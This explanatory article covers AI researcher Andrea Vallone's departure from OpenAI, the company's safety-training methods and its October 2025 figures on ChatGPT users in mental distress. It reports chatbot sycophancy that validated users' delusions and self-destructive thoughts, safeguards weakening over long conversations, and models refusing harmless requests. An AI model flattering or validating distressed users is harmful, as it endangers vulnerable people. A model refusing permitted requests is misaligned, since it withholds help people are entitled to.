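# Andrea Vallone's departure from OpenAI and the company's work on users in mental-health crises

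## Vallone's work on model policy at OpenAI, to August 2025

Andrea Vallone is an AI safety researcher who founded and led the model policy research team at OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Vallone helped shape how ChatGPT answered users in mental distress. On 24 November 2025, the magazine WIRED reported that Vallone would leave OpenAI at the end of the year. Gizmodo noted in *OpenAI Is Having a Mental Health Crisis* that the news followed months of complaints about the chatbot's effect on users in distress.

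According to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*, which covered Vallone's move in January 2026, Vallone spent three years at OpenAI and contributed to GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. In the final year, Vallone led research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency or a mental-health problem.

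Vallone co-wrote three papers in 2024 and 2025 on how a company gets a model to follow a written rule, a problem that underlies that research. The papers have ten, fifteen and seven authors, and Vallone is not the first author of any of them.

### From written rules to behaviour

A model policy is a set of written rules for how a model should respond to sensitive requests. For example, the rules might require a refusal when a user wants bomb-making instructions but allow a short story in which a character attempts suicide. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public but more general example of such rules. OpenAI acknowledges in it that the public text may omit some details and that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it.

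Post-training is meant to close that gap. A language model first learns to continue text by training on a vast collection of writing, and post-training then shapes how it behaves towards users. In the supervised stage, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model writes its own answers, a reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People rank alternative answers to the same prompt, and the reward model is trained to predict their rankings.

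In this arrangement, the policy reaches the model only through annotators, who read the rules and rank replies accordingly. The reward model has to infer the rules from those rankings. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe how this went wrong at OpenAI. The instructions left room for personal assumptions, which went into the data when some annotators, ranking replies to users who had raised self-harm, favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which was useless to anyone in another country.

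Another failure, harder to foresee, came after a first round of training on human rankings, when the model refused every harmless request in the test set. The researchers traced this to the training examples for harmless requests, only a third of which included a low-ranked answer. Although safety data made up only about 1% of the reward model's training data, this imbalance was enough to cause the failure. The researchers had to correct the data by hand and train again.

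### Rule-based rewards

The method Mu and colleagues proposed removes annotators from most of this process. A language model checks each answer against specific written rules, and the results become part of the training reward. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had already been using the method since the launch of GPT-4 when the paper came out. OpenAI also listed Vallone and Helyar as presenters of the research at an online event that September, under the same title.

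The procedure starts from two documents, a content policy and a behaviour policy. The content policy sorts requests by topic and by kind. Mu and colleagues used a simplified one with four topics: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Under self-harm, it separates users who voice a wish to die or ask for methods from users who want help with a text about suicide rates or a piece of fiction. The behaviour policy assigns a type of response to each kind of request. Requests for criminal advice get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help. Requests for help with the text on suicide rates or the fiction get a full answer. Users at risk get a soft refusal, in which the model declines to give methods but acknowledges their emotional state and gently encourages them to seek help.

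Researchers next break the behaviour policy down into propositions, which are short true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology". A good soft refusal must contain an apology that acknowledges the user's feelings and must encourage the user to seek professional help. Judgemental or threatening language makes it unacceptable. Smaller faults, such as the model claiming to have emotions, also count against it.

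A language model acting as a grader then answers yes or no to each proposition, and the method uses the probability it assigns to "yes". Mu and colleagues had observed that language models judge many small questions more accurately than one large one. The grader still has to be capable. On 518 answers the researchers had labelled by hand, mean accuracy was 94% for the largest grader and 44% for the smallest.

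The total reward is a sum:

R_total(p, c) = R_helpful(p, c) + Σ wᵢ φᵢ(p, c)

Here p is the prompt, c is the model's answer, and R_helpful is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness rankings. Each φᵢ is a feature with weight wᵢ. A feature is the probability of either a single proposition or the answer belonging to a broader class, such as "ideal".

To set the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt, ranging from ideal to plainly unacceptable, and looked for weights that would rank them correctly. For each pair in which answer a should outrank answer b, the penalty is max(0, 1 + R_total(b) − R_total(a)), which is zero when a scores at least one point higher than b. Each type of response has only about twenty weights, so the fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. When the policy changes, researchers can rewrite a rule and fit the weights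 again, whereas the older approach might have required months of new rankings to replace outdated ones.

The paper's sample answers to a user who asks how to end their life show which differences the rules detect. The model trained only to be helpful replied warmly and gave a US hotline number, which the researchers marked down for being specific to one country. The model trained on human rankings suggested reaching out to someone but did not mention professional help. The model trained with rule-based rewards gave an answer the researchers rated ideal, expressing sympathy, suggesting a mental health professional and declining the request.

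Mu and colleagues report an F1 score of 97.1 for the method as a whole, against 91.7 for human feedback and 95.8 for the helpful-only baseline. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the percentage of answers free of disallowed content and the percentage of harmless requests that the model did not refuse, so a low value for either lowers the score.

| Training | Free of disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
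|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human feedback | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The model trained with human feedback was the safest, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. The model trained with rule-based rewards beat the helpful-only baseline by only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.8 and 0.7. Its lead looks clearer on a separate set of 790 unsafe prompts from public chat logs, where 96% of its answers were free of disallowed content according to automatic grading, compared with 69% of the helpful-only model's.

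None of these F1 scores measures how the models treated a user at risk of self-harm. The human evaluators, who were researchers on the team, judged 283 prompts that called for a full answer and 70 that called for a hard refusal, but none that called for a soft refusal. In a different experiment, Mu and colleagues found that the style of soft refusals was poor at their default settings. It improved when they raised the number of soft-refusal prompts in training from about a quarter of the number of harmless prompts to roughly the same number.

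A larger gap is that Mu and colleagues put the design of good policies outside the scope of the paper. They assume that the relevant people have already deliberated and settled on a content policy and a behaviour policy. In mental health, the open question was what those policies should be. Their example rules, which they say do not reflect any real content policy, treat it as a flaw in a soft refusal if the model asks the user for more information or supplies resources such as links. A clinician might well object to either rule. The method cannot settle that disagreement, because it can train a model to follow a bad rule as readily as a good one.

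Mu and colleagues also caution that their approach suits behaviour that researchers can break down into explicit, easily judged propositions. It is easy to judge, for example, whether an answer contains an apology. The approach is much less promising for emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot that comes at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, because such reliance may build up over months of conversation without any single answer breaking a rule.

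### Deliberative alignment

Rule-based rewards built the policy into the reward, but the model was still not given the policy text during training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a summary of a paper Vallone co-authored, describes a method that used the text directly. Researchers gave a reasoning model the relevant policy text and recorded its reasoning and answers, then removed the text and trained the model on what they had recorded. They then applied reinforcement learning, using a reward model with access to the policies. The resulting model could recall the rules and apply them to a request before answering. OpenAI used the method for its o-series of reasoning models.

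### Safe-completions

Until then, safety training had mostly taught models to comply or refuse depending on what the user seemed to want. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that this makes models brittle. In their example, OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about the electrical circuit for setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It refused to give the same information when the researchers reworded the question to sound more sinister.

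A safe-completion is an answer that helps as far as the safety policy allows. In the supervised stage, the model learns to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. GPT-5, which was trained this way, withheld the figures in the pyrotechnics case, pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a list of questions for the supplier. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* presents the approach as the next step after rule-based rewards.

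In reinforcement learning, each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score s is 1 for an answer that fully complies with the policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with borderline cases in between. The helpfulness score h is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it helps indirectly by supporting the user's underlying well-being and goals, for instance with a well-explained refusal and useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two:

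r = h × s

Suppose a user in distress asks for a method of self-harm. The scores below are invented for illustration and do not come from the paper.

| Answer | h | s | r = h × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer that gives a method | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Supportive redirection towards help | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The harmful answer gets no reward, however well it serves the literal request, because the two scores are multiplied and no amount of helpfulness makes up for a safety score of zero. If the scores were added, the harmful answer would get 0.9, not far short of the bare refusal's 1.1. The bare refusal is safe but also gets almost no reward, which is the main change from training that simply rewarded a correct refusal. The 0.7 in the last row depends on a judgement about what actually helps a person in distress, which the formula takes as an input.

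Yuan and colleagues describe a redesigned policy for illicit behaviour. Under the old rule, the model had to refuse anything that resembled a request for advice or instructions on wrongdoing. Under the new one, the test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work but no usable procedure. If a user states a clear intention to do harm, the model should refuse courteously and disengage. That is a reasonable way to treat someone who wants to blow up a building, but treating someone who says they want to die the same way would contradict the soft-refusal rules of the year before.

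Safe-completions did well in tests by Yuan and colleagues, who drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and graded four answers to each. When they compared two models that differed only in their safety training, the one with safe-completions scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on malicious prompts, on a scale from 1 to 4, with similar safety. GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, beat o3 on safety by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and by 10 on malicious ones, though those two models also differ in many ways besides safety training.

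Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also favoured GPT-5 Thinking over o3. They compared the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour and rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe, against 85% of o3's. They found GPT-5 Thinking more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%.

The paper does not list self-harm among the topics of its 9,000 prompts. Illicit behaviour made up 67% of them, hate 14%, sensitive information 10% and erotic content 9%. The evaluation therefore supports safe-completions as a way to handle people who might misuse information, but does not show how well the method serves people who might be in danger themselves.

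### Distress and emotional reliance at the launch of GPT-5

OpenAI put safe-completions into all of its GPT-5 models. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 7 August, shows how far the work on distress had come. OpenAI already had a measure of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. It scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in post-training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy rate fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o, the previous default model, to 0.052 for its GPT-5 successor.

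OpenAI reported no such score for emotional dependency or mental distress. The company wrote that these situations were hard to measure, partly because they appeared to be rare, and that it was asking clinicians and human-computer interaction researchers to comment on its definitions and evaluation methods. The definitions had to come before post-training, which is part of the fourth step in the five-step process that OpenAI later set out in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. Before that step, staff map the possible harms, begin to measure them and have outside experts review the policies.

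In August 2025 OpenAI was still working out what to test for on mental health. Its first large mental-health update to ChatGPT's default model after the GPT-5 launch went live on 3 October, after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card*. By August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* included a set of mental-health benchmarks with simulated users.

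## Lawsuits and OpenAI's October 2025 report on users in distress

In 2025, ChatGPT's effect on vulnerable users became a public problem for OpenAI, largely because of GPT-4o. On 25 April, the company released an update that made the model so eager to please that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward, which probably helped weaken the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The company had no sycophancy test for new releases, and it released the update even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation, that the version OpenAI brought back was also sycophantic.

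When GPT-5 became the default in August, many users found it cold. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) describes customers lamenting the loss of models they had also used as therapists and friends. Willison (2025) quotes an announcement from the day after the launch that promised paying subscribers they could keep using GPT-4o.

On 26 August the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant and validated his self-destructive thoughts, according to the BBC's *Parents of teenager who took his own life sue OpenAI*. That day OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might first point a user to a suicide hotline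 but, many messages later, give an answer the safeguards should have prevented.

Seven more lawsuits followed on 6 November, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, as Ortutay reported in *He was 17 and asked ChatGPT for help* (2025). OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. Later that month, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported nearly 50 cases of people who had a mental-health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The count does not show how common such crises are or prove that the chatbot caused them.

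In its court response to the Raine complaint on 25 November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death and argued that the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to crisis resources and trusted people. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of blaming everyone else, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In a public statement the same day, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

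### Taxonomies and clinicians

OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* on 27 October 2025, after the Raine suit was filed and before the seven others. It covers the 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI listed only itself as the author, so the report is not evidence of what Vallone, who led research on the subject, personally did.

The first three of OpenAI's five steps, mapping, measuring and expert review, come before post-training. In the fourth step, OpenAI changes both the model and the product, and in the fifth it measures again and adjusts. The product changes included routing sensitive conversations to safer models, expanding access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take a break.

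The process depends on what OpenAI calls taxonomies. A taxonomy is a detailed guide that describes a type of sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired responses to it. OpenAI used three:

- **Severe mental health symptoms:** psychosis and mania, along with weaker signals such as isolated delusions.
- **Self-harm and suicide:** thoughts of either, including signs that only add up over a conversation.
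- **Emotional reliance:** signs of exclusive attachment to the model, as distinct from healthy use.

Depression did not get a taxonomy of its own because OpenAI considered that its work on suicide already dealt with the most acute form.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to the work, all from a network of nearly 300 clinicians that OpenAI had built. Between them, they wrote ideal answers to prompts, analysed and rated the models' answers, and advised on the general approach. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental-health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future models.

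### How many users

The report's most widely quoted figures are its estimates of how many users show signs of distress in a given week. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, put total weekly users at 800 million, according to *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products* (Paoli, 2025). Based on that total, the report's shares convert to the following numbers of users.

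| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure, since it also counts implicit indicators and thoughts of suicide without a plan.

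Gizmodo reported that roughly three million users displayed signs of serious mental health emergencies. The three rows add up to 2.96 million, but OpenAI noted that some users appear in more than one group. On these estimates, the true number is somewhere between 1.2 million, if the groups overlap as much as possible, and 2.96 million. "Emergencies" is also too strong for the third group, whose members may be unusually attached to a chatbot without being in immediate danger.

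The estimates are uncertain because the conditions are so rare. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, they came from a statistical sample of conversations analysed after GPT-5's release by the team of Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems. OpenAI warned that its detection tools have to allow some false positives to catch enough real cases, and compared this to testing for a rare disease.

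Even a low rate of false flags can greatly inflate an estimate of how many users are in distress, as an example with invented error rates shows. Suppose 200 out of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector flags 90% of them, or 180. Suppose it also wrongly flags 520 of the other 999,800 users, an error rate of about 0.05%. The detector then flags 700 people in total, or 0.07% of users. That is the share OpenAI reported, but 74% of the flags are false.

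A detector can also undercount. One that raised no false alarms but missed half of the real cases would flag only 700 of 1,400 people. OpenAI did not publish its detector's error rates or say whether it had corrected the estimates for them, but it said the figures might change materially as its methods improved.

One outside study supports OpenAI's estimate for psychosis less strongly than it appears to. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* uses patient records from a large US medical institution to put the prevalence of psychosis worsened by chatbots at 0.013%, and describes this as converging with OpenAI's figures. The researchers counted patients whose records described a chatbot making psychosis worse, while OpenAI counted users and messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause. Both percentages are small and they measure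 different things, so they could be close by chance.

Some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk. They pointed to people prone to delusional thinking, who by some estimates make up 5% to 15% of the population. These are people who might be vulnerable, so the figure does not contradict an estimate of how many show signs in one week.

### The reported improvements

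OpenAI said the October update reduced undesired responses, meaning answers that do not fully comply with the taxonomy, by 65% to 80%. The company measured the change in three ways.

| Area | Fall in undesired responses, production traffic | Fall against GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Compliant answers, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (n = 677) | 27% → 92% |
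| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (n = 630) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% (n = 507) | 50% → 97% |

The columns use different baselines. The production and automated figures compare the October model with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August, while the clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. The production figure for self-harm also reflects safeguards that OpenAI rolled out alongside the model, so post-training may not account for all of the improvement.

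The production figures are relative, and OpenAI did not publish the rates behind them. A 65% fall could mean that undesired responses went from 20% of the relevant answers to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. Some of these groups include more than a million people a week, so the difference is considerable.

The automated scores come from more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. According to OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card, published the same day, language models did the grading, and staff built the new tests around cases where existing models were not yet giving ideal answers. OpenAI stressed that the scores therefore do not describe typical conversations. If a company picks questions that its old model tends to get wrong, that model will score badly, and almost any different model will look like an improvement. This selection can't easily explain a jump as large as 27% to 92%,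 but it makes the 27% weak evidence of how the August model usually behaved.

On the automated test for severe symptoms, non-compliant answers fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, but the clinicians saw a drop of only 39%. The clinicians' comparison with GPT-4o should have made the gain look bigger, because OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer non-ideal responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The two tests may have used different conversations, so the numbers need not match. Still, the clinicians' figure is the better guide to how much the answers improved in professionals' judgment.

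The addendum also leaves some doubt about what the automated tests measured. It gives scores of 0.273 and 0.926 for mental health and 0.507 and 0.976 for emotional reliance. These are evidently the same results that the main report gives as percentages, but the main report describes them as the share of answers that comply with desired behaviour, while the addendum describes them as the share that contain nothing OpenAI's policy disallows. An answer could contain nothing disallowed and still be poor support for someone in distress. For self-harm, the addendum's scores rose from 0.874 to 0.933 for users who express intent and from 0.805 to 0.890 for users who ask for instructions. Neither matches the main report's rise from 77% to 91%, and OpenAI did not explain the difference.

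### Who set the standard

OpenAI wrote the taxonomies, chose the test cases and did the measuring. It used the taxonomies both to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score partly reflects how well the model learned OpenAI's own rules. Mu and colleagues had set aside the question of whether those rules are good.

The clinicians provided a partial check on those rules, but they often disagreed with one another. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if two people chose by coin toss. OpenAI published these figures and described the reliability as fair. If psychiatrists disagree about roughly one answer in four, a compliance score of 92% cannot mean that 92% of the answers would satisfy any given psychiatrist.

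Compliance also describes the model's answers rather than users' health. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model gently denies this, suggests grounding exercises and encourages the user to contact a professional, a friend or a doctor. It then invites them to keep talking. This seems much better than agreeing with the user, but OpenAI has no data on whether such users then call a doctor or just keep talking to the chatbot.

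Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021, criticised the company that same week in a New York Times essay, which DT Next republished as *Moral hazard*. Two weeks earlier, Altman had said that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health issues and would allow erotic content for verified adults. Adler considered the new statistics a small step but objected that they included no earlier figures to show whether things had improved. He wanted regular public reports, perhaps quarterly.

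The criticism is fair about the figures on users. OpenAI compared versions of its model but gave the share of users in distress for only one period, so outsiders could not tell whether that share was rising or falling. Further reports would help show a trend only if the method stayed stable, and OpenAI cautioned that future measurements might not be comparable with the October figures.

### Independent tests

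Outside researchers mostly agree that the GPT-5 models are better than GPT-4o at handling distress. In October 2025, the non-profit Common Sense Media and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition rather than a generic recommendation to call a hotline.

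*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 589 real conversation histories from 18 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Each model was given a history up to one of the user's messages, and another language model judged its reply. The rate of delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a user's delusion, was 32.3% for the older GPT-4 Turbo, 50.3% for GPT-4o and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. These results support the complaint that GPT-4o was a step backwards and show a large improvement since, but they do not isolate the effect of the October update, because GPT-5.4 came later. OpenAI partly funded the work through a grant programme.

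In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages over 30 days, simulating a user who drifts from mildly strange experiences into psychotic thinking. GPT-4o recognised the problem late and inconsistently. OpenAI's Instant and Thinking models recognised it but failed to safeguard the user, because they tended to offer all the help themselves. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, treated the experiences as a medical matter too early and disengaged.

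Long conversations remain a weak point. OpenAI reported in October that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. But Vasan found that GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company had made "meaningful improvements" on this problem. Moore and colleagues found that it persisted in 2026. When they added 350 earlier messages to the history, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

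Emotional reliance also looks harder to handle than OpenAI's score of 97% suggests. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) built 2,160 simulated crises from 18 real cases and classified each answer by whether it made harm more or less likely. GPT-5 was the best of four models; on average, 86.7% of its answers helped. It did worst on addiction (71.6%), a category that included scenarios such as a child who cannot stop talking to a chatbot. It also did worse at the first stage of a crisis (76.4%) than at the fourth (93.0%), when the signs were more obvious.

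The test could miss harm that builds up gradually, because GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judged each answer without seeing the earlier conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also did not include GPT-4o, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

Other researchers have found a similar difficulty with less obvious cases. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review covering older models, concludes that chatbots matched clinical benchmarks adequately at the extremes of risk but failed at intermediate levels. In one study it covers, GPT-4o recommended hospitalization for every veteran, no matter how acute the case was.

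OpenAI's newer models have not always been safer than earlier ones. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), 12% of GPT-5's answers on self-harm and suicide were harmful, compared with 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. On eating disorders, the figures were 18%, 58% and 54%. The rates for Ash, a rival chatbot, were 0.4% and 8.4%. These rates apply to one version of the prompt, and GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 almost never gave a direct answer to the riskiest questions about suicide. Even so, the rates are a reason not to assume that the gains of October 2025 carried over to later models.

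Most of these tests were run through a developer interface, without the memory and standing instructions that ChatGPT adds. Moore and colleagues found a delusional-behaviour rate of 86.2% in the original transcripts, compared with 50.3% when they ran GPT-4o again. They expected a gap because they had chosen conversations that were harmful, but they also suspect that features of the original chatbots contributed. If so, their test may understate how often such behaviour occurs in the products people use.

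## The departure and the explanations given for it

WIRED reported Vallone's planned departure four weeks after OpenAI published its figures on users in distress and, as Gizmodo noted, one day after the New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The day after WIRED's report, OpenAI answered the Raine lawsuit in court. Vallone does not appear to have given a public reason for leaving, though the timing made it easy to read the departure as a protest.

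Hayden Field reported in *An OpenAI safety research lead departed for Anthropic* (The Verge, 15 January 2026) that Vallone had joined the alignment team at Anthropic, the rival company that makes the chatbot Claude. Vallone would work under Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in May 2024 and publicly criticized its safety culture.

On 3 February, the Financial Times listed Vallone among senior staff who had left OpenAI over a change in the company's priorities. Vallone did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. The Irish Times also ran the article, under the title *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*.

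### What Vallone said

Field quotes two LinkedIn posts by Vallone. In the first, from around the time of the WIRED report, Vallone described the past year's research on distress and over-reliance as work on "a question with almost no established precedents". In the second, on 15 January, Vallone wrote of being "eager to continue my research at Anthropic", with a focus on alignment and on fine-tuning to shape Claude's behaviour "in novel contexts". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, so the new job overlaps with the post-training work at OpenAI. Neither quotation contains a complaint about OpenAI.

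The remark about precedents is accurate if it refers to agreed answers, but the worry was older than ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in 2020, OpenAI staff looked into Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create AI friends. Some Replika users said they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, tested how OpenAI's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some staff thought the arrangement with Replika was too risky, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

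Parting with one app left open how ChatGPT should respond to a lonely user. In 2026, Anthropic wrote on a page about wellbeing research grants that the industry was still working towards clear standards for users who seek companionship from a model or turn to it in a mental-health crisis.

Gizmodo wrote more broadly that ChatGPT's mental health team was "bleeding talent", but its article names only two people who left OpenAI, Vallone and Krueger. Krueger left in the spring of 2024, about a year and a half before Vallone, and Gizmodo describes Krueger as a former policy researcher rather than a member of any mental-health team. The article also mentions that OpenAI hired a psychiatrist full-time in March 2025. Vallone's departure matters because she led the research, but it is the article's only example of someone leaving the team, which is not enough to show a trend.

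### A move to continue the same research

Vallone may simply have taken a similar job at a competitor, as many researchers did at the time. TechCrunch's *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster* (Brandom, 2026) covers the move alongside the abrupt exit of three executives from the start-up Thinking Machines, all of whom went to OpenAI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Recruits Anthropic AI Safety Veteran Amid Senior Staff Departures* covers a safety researcher who moved in the opposite direction, from Anthropic to OpenAI. Researchers kept changing labs through the summer, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that in July Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

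Brandom saw Vallone's departure as part of a pattern, writing that Anthropic continued to pull alignment researchers away from OpenAI. The pattern could reflect discontent at OpenAI, or just Anthropic's appeal as an employer.

Anthropic's alignment team studies the risks of AI models, but it also develops methods and data for training Claude and works out what sort of character the assistant should have, so someone who works on distressed users may be less out of place there than it might seem. According to Field, Sam Bowman, one of the team's leaders, expressed pride on LinkedIn in how seriously Anthropic took the question of how an AI system should behave.

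Vallone's published work at Anthropic is consistent with this. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, published on 30 April 2026, lists Vallone as one of 24 authors, without specifying who did which part. The researchers started from a million conversations with Claude and kept one per user, which left about 639,000. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job or how to handle a partner.

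An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations about personal guidance. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Anthropic concentrated on relationships because they were a much more common subject, making up 12% of the conversations and, on these figures, about a third of the sycophantic ones. Typically, Claude agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped a user see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness. Claude was also sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back against its answers (18% of conversations compared with 9%).

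The researchers then wrote artificial relationship scenarios that included this kind of pressure. Claude produced two answers to each scenario, and a separate copy of Claude graded how well each answer followed Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave. The approach resembles the rule-based rewards Vallone had worked on at OpenAI.

To test the new models, the researchers took real conversations in which an older Claude had been sycophantic and had each new model continue them as if it had written the earlier replies. This is hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have already written. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, changed its answer when the user objected.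 Opus 4.7 said the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many things change between models. The study measures sycophancy rather than emotional reliance, and transcripts cannot show what users did after they closed the chat.

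This is good evidence that Vallone kept working on how a chatbot should treat people who bring it personal problems. It is weaker evidence about why Vallone left OpenAI, because someone who had left in frustration would probably have looked for similar work too.

### Growth and the "impossible" mission

Two unnamed people familiar with the exit told the Financial Times that Vallone had been given the "impossible" mission of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. The newspaper quoted only the word "impossible". It is unclear whether the two people were passing on Vallone's opinion or giving their own. They may have meant that the research was too difficult, or that OpenAI's other aims worked against it.

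The research was difficult, but Vallone would face the same difficulty at Anthropic, so it does little to explain her change of employer. As Anthropic explains on its grants page, the right answer can depend on what a user has revealed earlier. Advice on diet and exercise may be fine for most people but harmful to someone with a history of disordered eating.

A conflict between protecting users and growth would explain more. The warmth that makes people enjoy a chatbot and return to it can also deepen a lonely person's attachment. OpenAI had some evidence of this from a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which drew on survey answers from more than 4,000 users and a month-long experiment with 981 people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use harmed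 them, since people who are already struggling may turn to a chatbot more often, but in either case frequent use is poor evidence that a user is doing well.

The safety researchers took one practical idea from the study, which was to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. They were unsure how hard to press the product team for it, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

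The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a more direct example of the conflict. OpenAI had tested several candidate versions on some of its users, who preferred one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it every day. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that it was too prone to prolong conversations and validate the user.

GPT-5 reversed the trade-off and was safer but less warm. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, four of whom described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. News of Vallone's departure broke the following month.

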